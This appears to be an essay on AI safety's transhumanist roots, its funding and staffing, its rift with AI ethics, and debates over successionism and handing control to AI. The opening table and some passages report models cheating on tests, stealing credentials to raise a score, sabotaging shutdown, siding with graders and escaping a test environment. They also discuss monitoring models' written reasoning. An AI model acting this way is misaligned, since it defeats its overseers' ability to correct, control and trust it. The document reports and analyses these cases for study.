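| Interpretability | Machine learning and neuroscience | Probes found that Claude Fable 5 keeps track of which tasks are easy to cheat on |
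| Dangerous-capability testing | Computer security, with some questions from safety circles | METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol probing for hidden tests |
| Instrumental goals | Transhumanist circles, using economic theory | Agents stole credentials to raise a test score |
| Corrigibility | MIRI and Bostrom's institute, though Wiener saw the problem | o3 sabotaged its shutdown until the instructions were clear |
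| Deceptive alignment | Bostrom and the rationalists | o3 sided more with its grader as training went on; hidden goals remain unproven |
| Welfare of AI systems | Transhumanists and philosophers separately | Anthropic has a rule against cruelty; nobody has shown that a model can suffer |
| Pacing | Biology, drug regulation, Good and Bostrom | Proposals, but no results yet |

### Without the transhumanists

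Companies would probably have developed the first four strands anyway, because they needed to make their models do what customers wanted and to keep criminals from misusing them. Somebody would also have discovered that a machine can get the right answer for the wrong reason. Højmark and colleagues mention a program that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays but had partly learned to recognise which hospital had taken the picture. The medical researchers who exposed this in 2018 did not need a theory of superintelligence to find it.

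Without transhumanists, the other strands would probably have come later. Instrumental goals, corrigibility and deceptive alignment all concern machines that understand their own situation, and no such machines existed to study when Omohundro gave his talk. Wiener's example suggests that a clear warning in a famous journal was not enough to make researchers work on the problem. They also had to believe that such machines were coming, and for about two decades most of the people who believed this strongly enough to write papers were transhumanists or had got the idea from them.

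By the mid-2020s researchers could hardly have missed the behaviour. In targeted tests of the two copies of o3, Højmark and colleagues found explicit reasoning about graders in nearly a third of the transcripts. Any competent engineer who read them would have started asking what else the model was doing to raise its score. By that measure, the theorists described deceptive alignment about five years early and instrumental goals perhaps fifteen years early. Nobody could have run the decisive experiments until suitable models arrived, but by then there were definitions to test and people who had spent years thinking about them. Interest in the welfare of AI systems would presumably have followed once millions of people were talking to chatbots every day, though perhaps no company would have had a rule about it by 2026.

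The early start may also have had a drawback. Højmark and colleagues wrote their fake documents to describe only what graders and other authorities wanted, never how AI systems behaved, because a model might simply imitate the behaviour. Companies train their models on internet text, which includes decades of essays and novels about machines that deceive their makers. Some of the behaviour that researchers now find may be imitation of those writings.

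## How much of the old network still staffs and funds AI safety?

Very few people who work on AI safety today can have belonged to a transhumanist group in the 1990s, since many were small children then. Their connection to transhumanism comes mostly through effective altruism, which took up Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments about AI and now supplies most of the field's charitable money and many of its recruits. Governments, universities and AI companies have also brought in people with no ties to either movement, though nobody has good figures for how many.

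### One community in several places

Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors, including colleagues from Princeton CITP, studied this network in "Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety" (2024). An epistemic culture is the habits a group uses to decide what counts as knowledge and whose opinion to trust. Ahmed and her co-authors looked for those habits in web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

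They argue that these activities reinforce each other, and begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, decides to work on the risks of AI and takes a job building language models. In their spare time, the student reads safety papers on the community's forums. Prizes can work in a similar way. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grant-making body, offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its forecasts about AI. Entrants had to respond to the fund's own forecasts, and people who already read the forums were the most likely to do so.

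Ahmed and her co-authors conclude that several overlapping groups have merged into one community on AI. Its members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations, and bring its assumptions with them. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* draws on the study to describe a culture in which people fear that machines may destroy humanity but also expect unimaginable benefits from them. Drexler expressed the same combination of fear and hope in 1986.

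The study describes how the community works but doesn't count its members. It draws on places where effective altruists and longtermists gather, so it was bound to feature them and would miss a university statistician who works on reliable classifiers and never opens LessWrong. It also deliberately excludes AI ethics, and much of its evidence dates from around 2022, before governments had set up safety institutes.

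### How many people, and how they got there

Staff estimates for a little over a hundred organisations add up to about 1,100 full-time AI safety workers in September 2025, compared with about 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar things. The estimates are based on organisations' websites and a fair amount of guesswork. For example, they include ten technical researchers at one Berkeley research centre, where a member of the centre would count 18. They also leave out people who do safety research at a university or company without calling it that.

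The count includes about five people at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford closed in 2024. Even if the MIRI figure is several times too low, the two institutes that did most to start the field now employ a tiny share of the people in it. Any influence the old network still has must come through the people it recruited and the money it attracted.

Real careers can closely resemble that of Ahmed's imagined student. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Asya describes how Marius Hobbhahn was handed a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He went on to study machine learning, joined MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, and then founded Apollo Research, which later helped to test whether OpenAI's o3 was trying to please its grader. But another researcher, Max, decided in high school that human-level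 AI was coming and that somebody should make sure it went well, without knowing that anyone was working on it.

Asya works for Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. In 2023 her team surveyed 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, and asked them to name the four biggest influences on their careers.

| Influence | Share who named it |
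|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers service | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| Bostrom's Oxford institute | 3% |

At most 21 per cent of respondents named any of the last four. That probably understates Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's influence, because a student group may hand out their books and then get the credit. Still, most of these people seem to have met the old arguments through an organisation that effective altruists had built. The sample favours people who came that way, because the survey was partly meant to evaluate the team's own grants. Sixty per cent of respondents named something the team was funding.

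Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through a post on LessWrong. Most were under 30. Only about 40 per cent had been involved for two years or more, so the majority had arrived since early 2022. About 55 per cent called themselves politically progressive and only four people were conservatives, whereas the Extropians were libertarians. Because of how it recruited, the survey mostly reached LessWrong readers, and it may have missed senior researchers who were too busy to reply.

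No published survey seems to give the share of AI safety workers who call themselves effective altruists, rationalists or transhumanists. Such a figure would be useful but hard to interpret, because some people close to effective altruism reject the label, as Daniela Amodei does, and others might go to its conferences just to find a job.

### Who pays

Funding is easier to trace than staffing. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen main funders, with estimates of what each gave in 2025 and expects to give in 2026.

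| Funder | Where the money comes from | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | A large stake in OpenAI | None | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Wealthy donors whom it advises | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss non-profit's own funds | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | Not listed | $100m |
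| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined by Moskovitz in 2026 | $35m | $64m |
| Seven others | Various | $32m | $138m |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and will supply about 54 per cent in 2026. Both percentages are rough, because some funders give through each other and some of the totals include other causes. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a narrower figure of $351 million for its 2025 spending on technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, which would make its share about 69 per cent. The table leaves out government spending and what AI companies pay their own safety staff, so these are shares of charitable funding only.

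Coefficient's share is falling even though its spending is growing very fast. It committed $352 million in August 2026, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its founders came to AI through effective altruism, and its chief executive said in Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the subject had seemed "a lot weirder" ten years earlier. Some of its staff have older connections. Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran Yudkowsky's institute, was one of two grant-makers who recommended giving Epoch AI $68 million over three years.

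The money is also more concentrated than a list of thirteen funders suggests. Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, with the rest coming from Tallinn. Both men are also funding the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new grant-making scheme that expects to give away about $45 million. Yudkowsky is one of its fifteen confirmed evaluators. But Coefficient Giving is looking for other donors. It directed over $200 million from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna in 2025, across all its causes, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

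Hardly any of this money goes to transhumanist projects. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants at 86 per cent. In 2026 the fund opened a round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", which sounds close to the Extropians' interests, but set aside only $2 million to $4 million for it.

The largest new source is the OpenAI Foundation, at about 13 per cent of the expected 2026 total. By November it had not published a list of its grants in this area. Other new money comes from Schmidt Sciences, set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, and from Jan Beckers, a German technology investor who has committed €50 million over three to seven years. Old and new funders often support the same groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the research group's backers, including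 Coefficient, Tallinn's fund, Schmidt Sciences, a Washington research centre and a fund supported by the AI companies' trade body.

### Newcomers with other reasons

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could talk freely about the dangers of AI. He had come to think digital networks might learn better than brains do. If a thousand copies of a model each train on different data, averaging the changes to their connections gives every copy what all the others have learned. People have to share what they know through sentences, which is much slower. This argument doesn't depend on Good's intelligence explosion or on anything transhumanist. Discussing the risks with Bostrom, a transhumanist, years earlier had not persuaded Hinton to stop his research.

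Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton for work on neural networks, shifted his priorities to AI safety in the months after ChatGPT appeared. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which is backed by about thirty countries. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that wants to build AI systems that explain the world without pursuing goals. Tallinn was one of its first backers, so newcomers who reach their own conclusions about AI risk may still depend on the old network's donors to act on them.

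Governments began hiring in 2023. Britain's AI Security Institute has roughly 75 people in the 2025 count, more than any other organisation. But the new institutes recruited partly from the old network, because few other people had the experience. Paul Christiano, who founded the non-profit that METR grew out of, became head of safety at the American government's centre. People also move from government into the network. Geoffrey Irving was the British institute's chief scientist and now leads Resolution, an alignment organisation to which Coefficient has given $160 million, its largest AI safety grant.

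Company staff are the hardest group to count. The 2025 estimate is 40 people at Google DeepMind and 25 at OpenAI, including policy staff, but these numbers are probably much too low. The number of AI company employees who signed the public letter *Pacing the Frontier* is about the same as the estimate's total for the entire field. Most of them presumably don't do safety research, but they cared enough about the problem to sign.

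University groups are newer than MIRI but still connected to the network. Students at Harvard started one by meeting weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk, and one of them had received a copy of Toby Ord's book on the subject as a freshman. Coefficient funds many of these groups. The groups recruit people who have never heard of the Extropians and often introduce them to ideas that came from the Extropians' mailing list.

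### Safety and ethics

Researchers in AI ethics study many of the same systems as AI safety researchers but mostly have different training, funders and conferences. Much of the work in AI ethics is AI safety under the wide definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend, but the two groups often treat each other as rivals.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mapped the AI ethics and AI safety literatures using the titles and abstracts of 3,550 papers that had appeared by July 2025. For ethics, they took all 1,770 papers from the field's two main conferences since 2018. Safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so they started with 383 papers from an earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 laboratories and other groups, as well as individual researchers. They left out blog posts and papers about a single application, such as electricity grids. The ethics half of the map therefore contains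 what two conferences accepted, while the safety half contains what certain researchers chose to list.

Some of the differences are large. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" appear almost only in the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" almost only in the safety papers. One of the two researchers then labelled every paper by the risks it discussed. Only the ethics papers had much discussion of bosses who manage workers by algorithm, or of people who cannot appeal an automated decision. Only the safety papers had much discussion of AI systems that improve themselves or collude with each other.

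The AI ethics and AI safety literatures overlap in seven areas: opaque models, badly specified systems, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data, malicious use, and conditions that change after training. Researchers in the two fields often want different things from the same research. An ethics researcher may want a model's decision explained so that a rejected loan applicant can challenge it, while a safety researcher wants to know whether the model is hiding something.

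Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the safety and ethics literatures are growing more alike. They used a program to turn each abstract into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar subjects, and to compare the lists year by year. Safety papers have been moving towards the average ethics paper, rather than the reverse. The convergence may be real, but they warn that some of it may come from people using the same chatbots to polish their prose.

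Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own camp. The study started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a list of keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of these papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if two camps of similar size chose partners at random. Five per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the camps.

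The separation is less complete than the 83 per cent suggests, because about half of these authors had written papers that matched keywords from both lists. But the data may understate the separation, because Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, and the safety researchers who keep most to themselves are the most likely to skip conferences.

An argument about priorities underlies the separation. Many ethics researchers say that talk of unlikely catastrophes takes money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that they can't tell from a demand for justice what to change in a model. The complaint about attention seems stronger to me than the one about money, because a minister with one afternoon for AI policy has to choose what to hear about. Moskovitz and Tallinn gave because they feared a catastrophe, and there is little reason to think they would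 otherwise have paid for research on biased hiring software.

### What insularity costs

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that safety researchers avoided the slowness of universities but also lost some useful checks. Transformer is an AI news site funded mainly by Coefficient, so this criticism comes partly from inside. Many researchers publish first on LessWrong or a related forum, where the people who reply tend to share their assumptions. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, found that researchers outside universities gave three reasons for avoiding the usual conferences: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write conference papers, and they were too busy.

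One result, according to researchers who study language processing, is that newcomers to interpretability keep reinventing existing methods because they don't read the older literature. Another is the risk that researchers see what they expect to see. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compare work on scheming, in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers wanted the animals to talk, so they read too much into striking anecdotes. The critics note that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors, most of whom already expected powerful AI soon.

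Safety researchers do sometimes correct such readings themselves. For example, two at Google DeepMind traced o3's apparent resistance to shutdown to unclear instructions. This did not require peer review by a journal. However, the community is better placed to catch a badly designed experiment than an assumption that nearly all its members share.

Defenders of the field say universities left it little choice. Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Peer review is also slow and often poor, and some reviewers now have a chatbot do it for them. Hobbhahn says even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time when new models keep coming out.

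That explains well how the habit began, but it is a weaker excuse for keeping it. Saphra now calls safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students, and applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years. A field with over a billion dollars a year could pay hostile experts to check its most important results within days.

The field may also have lost allies by being insular. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a survey in which 17 prominent safety experts named the community's biggest mistakes, and "being too insular" was one of the two most common answers. In March 2026, a San Francisco protest against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. Polling suggests that women are over twice as worried about AI as men, yet Berg and colleagues found that men outnumber women in alignment research by at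 least five to one. Most people who dislike AI are worried about jobs, their children or a nearby data centre, and they rank extinction last among their worries.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks that trying to win those people over would be a mistake. He argues that a popular movement would have to take up every complaint about AI and would drop extinction first. The field would also risk its best asset, its reputation among politicians for expertise. This is a reasonable worry about child-safety laws and bans on data centres, which might pass without making a dangerous model any safer. But officials can hardly rely on experts they suspect of speaking for a clique, and even the field's older figures have begun to look for allies elsewhere. In February 2026 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares met at MIRI's offices in Berkeley with Senator Bernie Sanders, who had come to the subject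 through his distrust of billionaires.

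## Do people who work on AI safety still want a posthuman future?

Some of the best-known people in AI safety do. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants the world to stop building superintelligence now but hopes for one eventually, and Nick Bostrom still looks forward to much longer lives. Others in the field want AI to remain a tool permanently. Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of safety researchers what future they want, so most of the evidence comes from interviews, blog posts and guesses.

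People who argue about this often confuse three aims. One is to keep human beings alive and in charge of their own future. Another is to let people become posthuman if they choose to, through longer lives, altered brains or uploading. The third is successionism, the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good. A person can hold the first two together, for example by wanting elected governments to license life-extension drugs. People could also stay alive without staying in charge, living safely and comfortably under AI systems that made every important decision. Critics call support for that arrangement "handoverism".

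### Who would welcome a successor?

Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium held in New York in September 2025 about building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. The organiser, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella, compared consciousness to a flame and asked whether humanity was the best torch to carry it. A researcher from a major AI company told the journalist Sigal Samuel, who attended, that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it. Staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also attended, but their attendance is poor evidence of what they believe. Some guests were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going, and Brad Carson, a former congressman, came to argue that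 AI should be a tool.

Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, collects the views of better-known successionists in *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026). Rich Sutton, who shared a Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from rewards, says that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that people should not resist it. He has also said that human extinction would be acceptable if people were really keeping the universe from being as good as it could be. Larry Page reportedly called digital life "the natural and desirable next step", though the public knows his views only from other people's accounts. The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism in 2022 and wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. According to Vox, he has written that his movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

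None of these three people works on AI safety, so their statements are better evidence about people who build or promote AI than about people who worry about it.

Elon Musk has moved closer to them. In August 2014 he tweeted that he hoped "we're not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*. A boot loader is the small program that loads a computer's operating system at startup and is then no longer needed. On 5 October 2026 Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) reproduces alarmed replies from several people who thought he was now ready to replace humanity.

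Musk doesn't say in the post what would happen to the boot loader afterwards. He was clearer two weeks later in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, which appears in Chinese translation in Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026). He said lasting human control would be unworkable once machines think far faster than people. He expected a superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without actively ruling them. To make this more likely, he wants developers to give AI a love of truth and curiosity about the universe, so that it finds human civilisation worth preserving. Musk has apparently given up on people staying in charge but still hopes they will survive. His comparison is a reason to doubt the plan, since curious people have also kept chimpanzees in laboratories.

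### OpenAI's promise to stay in control

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, took the opposite position on 30 November, writing that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its own future (reported in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before it passes each one.

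Altman and Brockman suggest using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of eight, and a better model would score lower. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment. That suggests it will make some sacrifices for safety, but a pause that one company chooses for itself is much easier than giving up superintelligence.

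The promise also leaves room for a posthuman future. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* sets limits on AI relative to people, and Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman saying the limits can rise "as human capabilities grow". If technology made people cleverer, the rule would allow cleverer machines. Altman predicted in 2017 that people would merge with AI, and he could still believe that while supporting the new proposal. He seems to hold both of the first two aims.

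Altman does reject handing control to AI. In a November interview he said that he and Brockman agreed that this would be a "terrible idea", and that it could happen by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Brockman said in the same interview that researchers now monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes down, but that more powerful models can increasingly do complex work without writing their reasoning down, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Небезпечна ідея. Сем Альтман виступив проти передавання контролю над майбутнім штучному інтелекту* (2026). OpenAI wants its first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, so it may reach that limit sooner than it would like.

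### Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, expects smarter-than-human AI to be "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone builds it this decade (*The Problem*, 2024). In a January 2026 debate with three other former Extropians, Yudkowsky proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. Mindplex reports that he would call the treaty a success even if it started a conventional war, as long as humanity survived. Max More answered that everyone now alive will die of ageing, and that AGI could help prevent that.

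Yudkowsky objects to the machines that people would build now. He said in an interview that he would ultimately give up humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed their lives, but he added that nobody faces that choice. So although he accepts successionism in a thought experiment, he campaigns harder than almost anyone to prevent it in practice.

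Other evidence about him is weaker. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, says that Yudkowsky sees ethical reasons to get rid of people, and quotes him asking whether we are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. But the words "to keep around", which make the question sinister, are outside the quotation marks. Someone who wanted to make people happier could just as well ask whether they are too sad.

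Bostrom talks about the benefits of advanced AI more than he used to. He says it could eventually raise average life expectancy to between 1,200 and 1,400 years, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans* (2026). People would live about that long if they stopped ageing and kept the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, which is roughly 0.07 per cent a year in rich countries (1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400).

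Such a long life changes the case for taking risks. In a paper on the best time to build superintelligence, also from 2026, Bostrom compares it to a dangerous operation for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Take someone who expects to live another 40 years. Suppose that superintelligence would either kill everybody at once or let people live for 1,400 years. The gamble offers that person more years on average as long as the chance of disaster is below

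1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 per cent.

Bostrom doesn't recommend going ahead at such odds, because waiting might improve them. He favours moving quickly until a superintelligence is within reach and then pausing briefly to make it safe. His calculation counts only people who are already alive. "Astronomical Waste" counted everyone who might ever live, so even a very long delay seemed a small loss.

Yudkowsky and Bostrom both still hope that people will become more than they are now, but Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt to AI development and Bostrom wants a short pause near the end of it. They differ mainly over how likely disaster is and how much a delay would reduce the risk. A safety researcher's transhumanism is therefore a poor guide to which policy they support.

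### Hendrycks's case against utilitarians

Hendrycks thinks the successionists to fear are people in AI companies who quietly accept total utilitarianism and apply it to machines. On that view, if AI systems can feel pleasure, their pleasure counts as much as a person's. If they can also feel more of it for each unit of electricity, and exist in far greater numbers, a utilitarian should want most resources to go to them. Hendrycks fears that companies might build such a "utility monster", which philosophers used to discuss as an objection to utilitarianism.

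He finds the beginnings of this view in "Sharing the World with Digital Minds", a paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom. They call such AIs "super-beneficiaries" and consider a compromise in which the AIs get 99.99 per cent of all resources and people get the other 0.01 per cent. Hendrycks says this would leave people in a terrarium. The terrarium would be large, since 0.01 per cent of the stars in Bostrom's supercluster is a billion, or one for every eight people now alive. A better objection than the size of the share is that people might not be able to make the AIs keep to the bargain.

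Hendrycks also recalls that Bostrom's Oxford institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life that began on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans. If happy AIs replaced humanity, only the second kind of disaster would have happened. The distinction is useful, and a person can draw it without being indifferent to human extinction. But it's worth asking people who promise to reduce existential risk which of the two they mean, since they may not be promising to preserve humanity.

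Hendrycks thinks utilitarians are more dangerous than accelerationists such as Verdon because there are more of them, especially among the leaders of AI companies, and because their view sounds kind. An employee can speak up for the welfare of all sentient beings without embarrassment. By contrast, Michael Druggan, who expressed accelerationist opinions online while he worked at xAI, soon announced that he had lost his job because of his posts.

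Hendrycks takes his numbers from Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. Critch estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be morally superior to people, and that another 5 per cent or so would accept it because AI will be fitter to survive. Hendrycks mentions no survey or other method behind either figure, so they appear to be Critch's impressions of his profession. Such impressions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which is as large as the difference between the two groups. The estimates also cover AI professionals in general, most of whom don't work on safety and very few of whom run companies. Some of the 10 per cent may not be utilitarians, since a person could think AI morally superior because it might be more honest or less cruel.

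To show that utilitarians have influence, Hendrycks lists friendships, marriages and shared houses that connect Anthropic's leaders to effective altruism. These ties show who knows whom, and he concedes that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction.

He replies that they wouldn't have to. Suppose the public votes to keep people in control of society and to limit what AI may do. A utilitarian at an AI company might see this as a terrible and possibly permanent mistake, and release an AI capable of taking over. This is a serious worry. If the utilitarian thinks that a universe of happy AIs would be a thousand times as good as one that people control, then even a 1 per cent chance of the first is worth ten times as much as the certainty of the second. On this simple calculation of expected value, a 99 per cent chance of destroying everything would be an acceptable risk.

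Effective altruists who discussed the essay online thought it misrepresented them. They pointed out that their movement is almost obsessed with preventing human extinction. They also said a utilitarian needs to solve alignment, because a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal rather than anyone's well-being. This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarians want to rush, but it doesn't address Hendrycks's scenario, in which the employee already trusts the AI.

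They also object that utilitarians may doubt whether AI systems can be happy. Doubt alone changes little in a simple expected-value calculation, because a small chance of an enormous benefit can still outweigh everything else. The fear that AIs might suffer matters more, because suffering could make the total negative. A cautious utilitarian also has a reason to wait, because people who keep control can hand it over later, when they know more, but probably couldn't take it back. Hendrycks's rogue employee must therefore be confident about consciousness and ethics, and sure that the public will never agree to hand over control. Such people may exist, but Hendrycks hasn't shown that they are common.

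The critics were hardest on his alternative, eigenism, which says that each person should care about others in proportion to how closely they are connected. This explains why parents put their own children first, but people often feel closer to others of their own race or sex too. One critic also found that a table in the eigenism paper gives a family dog about three-quarters of the weight of all strangers from other cultures combined. Hendrycks rejects impartiality mostly because he dislikes where it leads, and slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason.

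Hendrycks wants the American government to block the influence of utilitarians in AI companies once AI can do more of the research. A rule that no employee can release a powerful model alone would deal with his scenario without anyone having to examine the staff's moral philosophy, though it wouldn't restrain a chief executive.

### Does wanting enhancement mean wanting humans gone?

Émile Torres objects to the word "successionism" because it makes the problem sound too small. Torres says that people who want separate AIs to displace humanity are only one faction, and that many others in Silicon Valley want to become digital beings themselves and would be horrified if a machine unconnected to them took over the universe. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist" and expects them to argue more about which kind of extinction is best.

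Some people fit neither group neatly. *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) describes an interview in which Peter Thiel, an early funder of Yudkowsky's institute, hesitated for a long time before agreeing that the human race should survive. Thiel then said that he wanted people to be able to transform their hearts, minds and bodies, but he did not want to become a computer program, saying "I'd rather have my body".

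Some people want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary humans, which Torres calls the "coexistence view" and considers totally implausible. Torres argues that posthumans would run the economy, science and politics, and sees no reason why they would keep ordinary people around, since ordinary people would be useless to posthumans while using up land and energy.

This is a prediction, so it can't show what anyone wants. A person who hopes for coexistence may be naive without secretly wishing for extinction. "Extinction" also covers very different events. It could mean that machines kill all eight billion people, or that everybody gradually chooses to become something else, which would end the biological species without anyone dying. Someone might regret the second outcome, but it would be a different kind of loss.

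As a prediction, the argument depends on whether the posthumans would care about people. They would give up very little by leaving people alone, since the Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky has used the same fact to argue that a superintelligence would not spare the Earth. He says that a billionaire could give a stranger $77 without noticing but usually doesn't, and that a machine that cared nothing for people would likewise take the last of the sunlight. Yudkowsky and Torres agree about what indifferent beings would do, but disagree about whether anyone could create powerful beings that care about people, which is the goal of alignment research. Posthumans who had once been human might also keep some affection for their human relatives.

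Torres's worry is stronger if it doesn't assume hostility. If some people became much more capable, employers would prefer them, and everyone else might have to choose between enhancement and poverty, which isn't much of a choice. Robin Hanson described this kind of pressure among uploads in 1994. People can want the option of enhancement without wanting humans gone, but if they also want ordinary people to remain, they need a plan for how those people will keep their incomes, land and votes.

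Torres is right that far more people in AI hope for a posthuman future than are openly successionist, but some of the evidence Torres gives is weak. Dario Amodei has written that uploads might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations, and warned that they carry risks. Torres adds that transcendence is "the ultimate end-goal", which Amodei does not say in the quoted passage.

### Permanent limits and handing over control

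The aims matter most when someone proposes a decision that people can't reverse. In October 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and one of the best-known rationalist writers, wrote in a passage Torres quotes that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Alexander wants to give scientists time to solve alignment first. Someone who only wanted people to stay alive and in charge could happily accept a permanent ban. Some campaigners want a ban that would allow powerful AI tools but not autonomous AI that is generally more capable than people.

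People divide differently over handing control to AIs. Alexander helped set out a scenario called "Plan A". As Torres describes it, people eventually give power to AIs they have good reason to trust. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) dislikes the idea but says the only alternative he knows that isn't at least as doomed is not building superintelligence. If he is right, Altman and Brockman's promise amounts to a promise not to build it, whatever they intended.

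Williams argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (2026) that effective altruists are too open to handing the future to AI. Amodei rejected the suggestion that he or Anthropic supports a handover. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), Williams thinks the suggestion is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been more explicit. Williams also cites the writer Ruxandra Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports a handover.

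That would be a striking figure, but "supports" may include people who are only resigned to a handover. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes someone at a big AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule over people permanently. He told her that this was "not my preferred outcome" but was much better than everybody dying. He was resigned to it because he thought nobody could stop superintelligence, and he might well have preferred a ban if he had thought one possible. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she wrote this, so her sense of the community is unlikely to be exact.

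| Decision | Keep people alive and in charge | Let people become posthuman | Let AI replace humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban smarter-than-human AI permanently | Acceptable, perhaps ideal | Usually too high a price | Wrong |
| Give final authority to AIs that people trust | No | Only if the AIs would protect people's choices | Yes |
| Allow radical enhancement | Only if people who refuse it keep their say | Yes | Makes little difference |
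| Delay a new model to make it safer | Yes | Yes, if the delay isn't too long | Yes for those who want happy successors, no for accelerationists |

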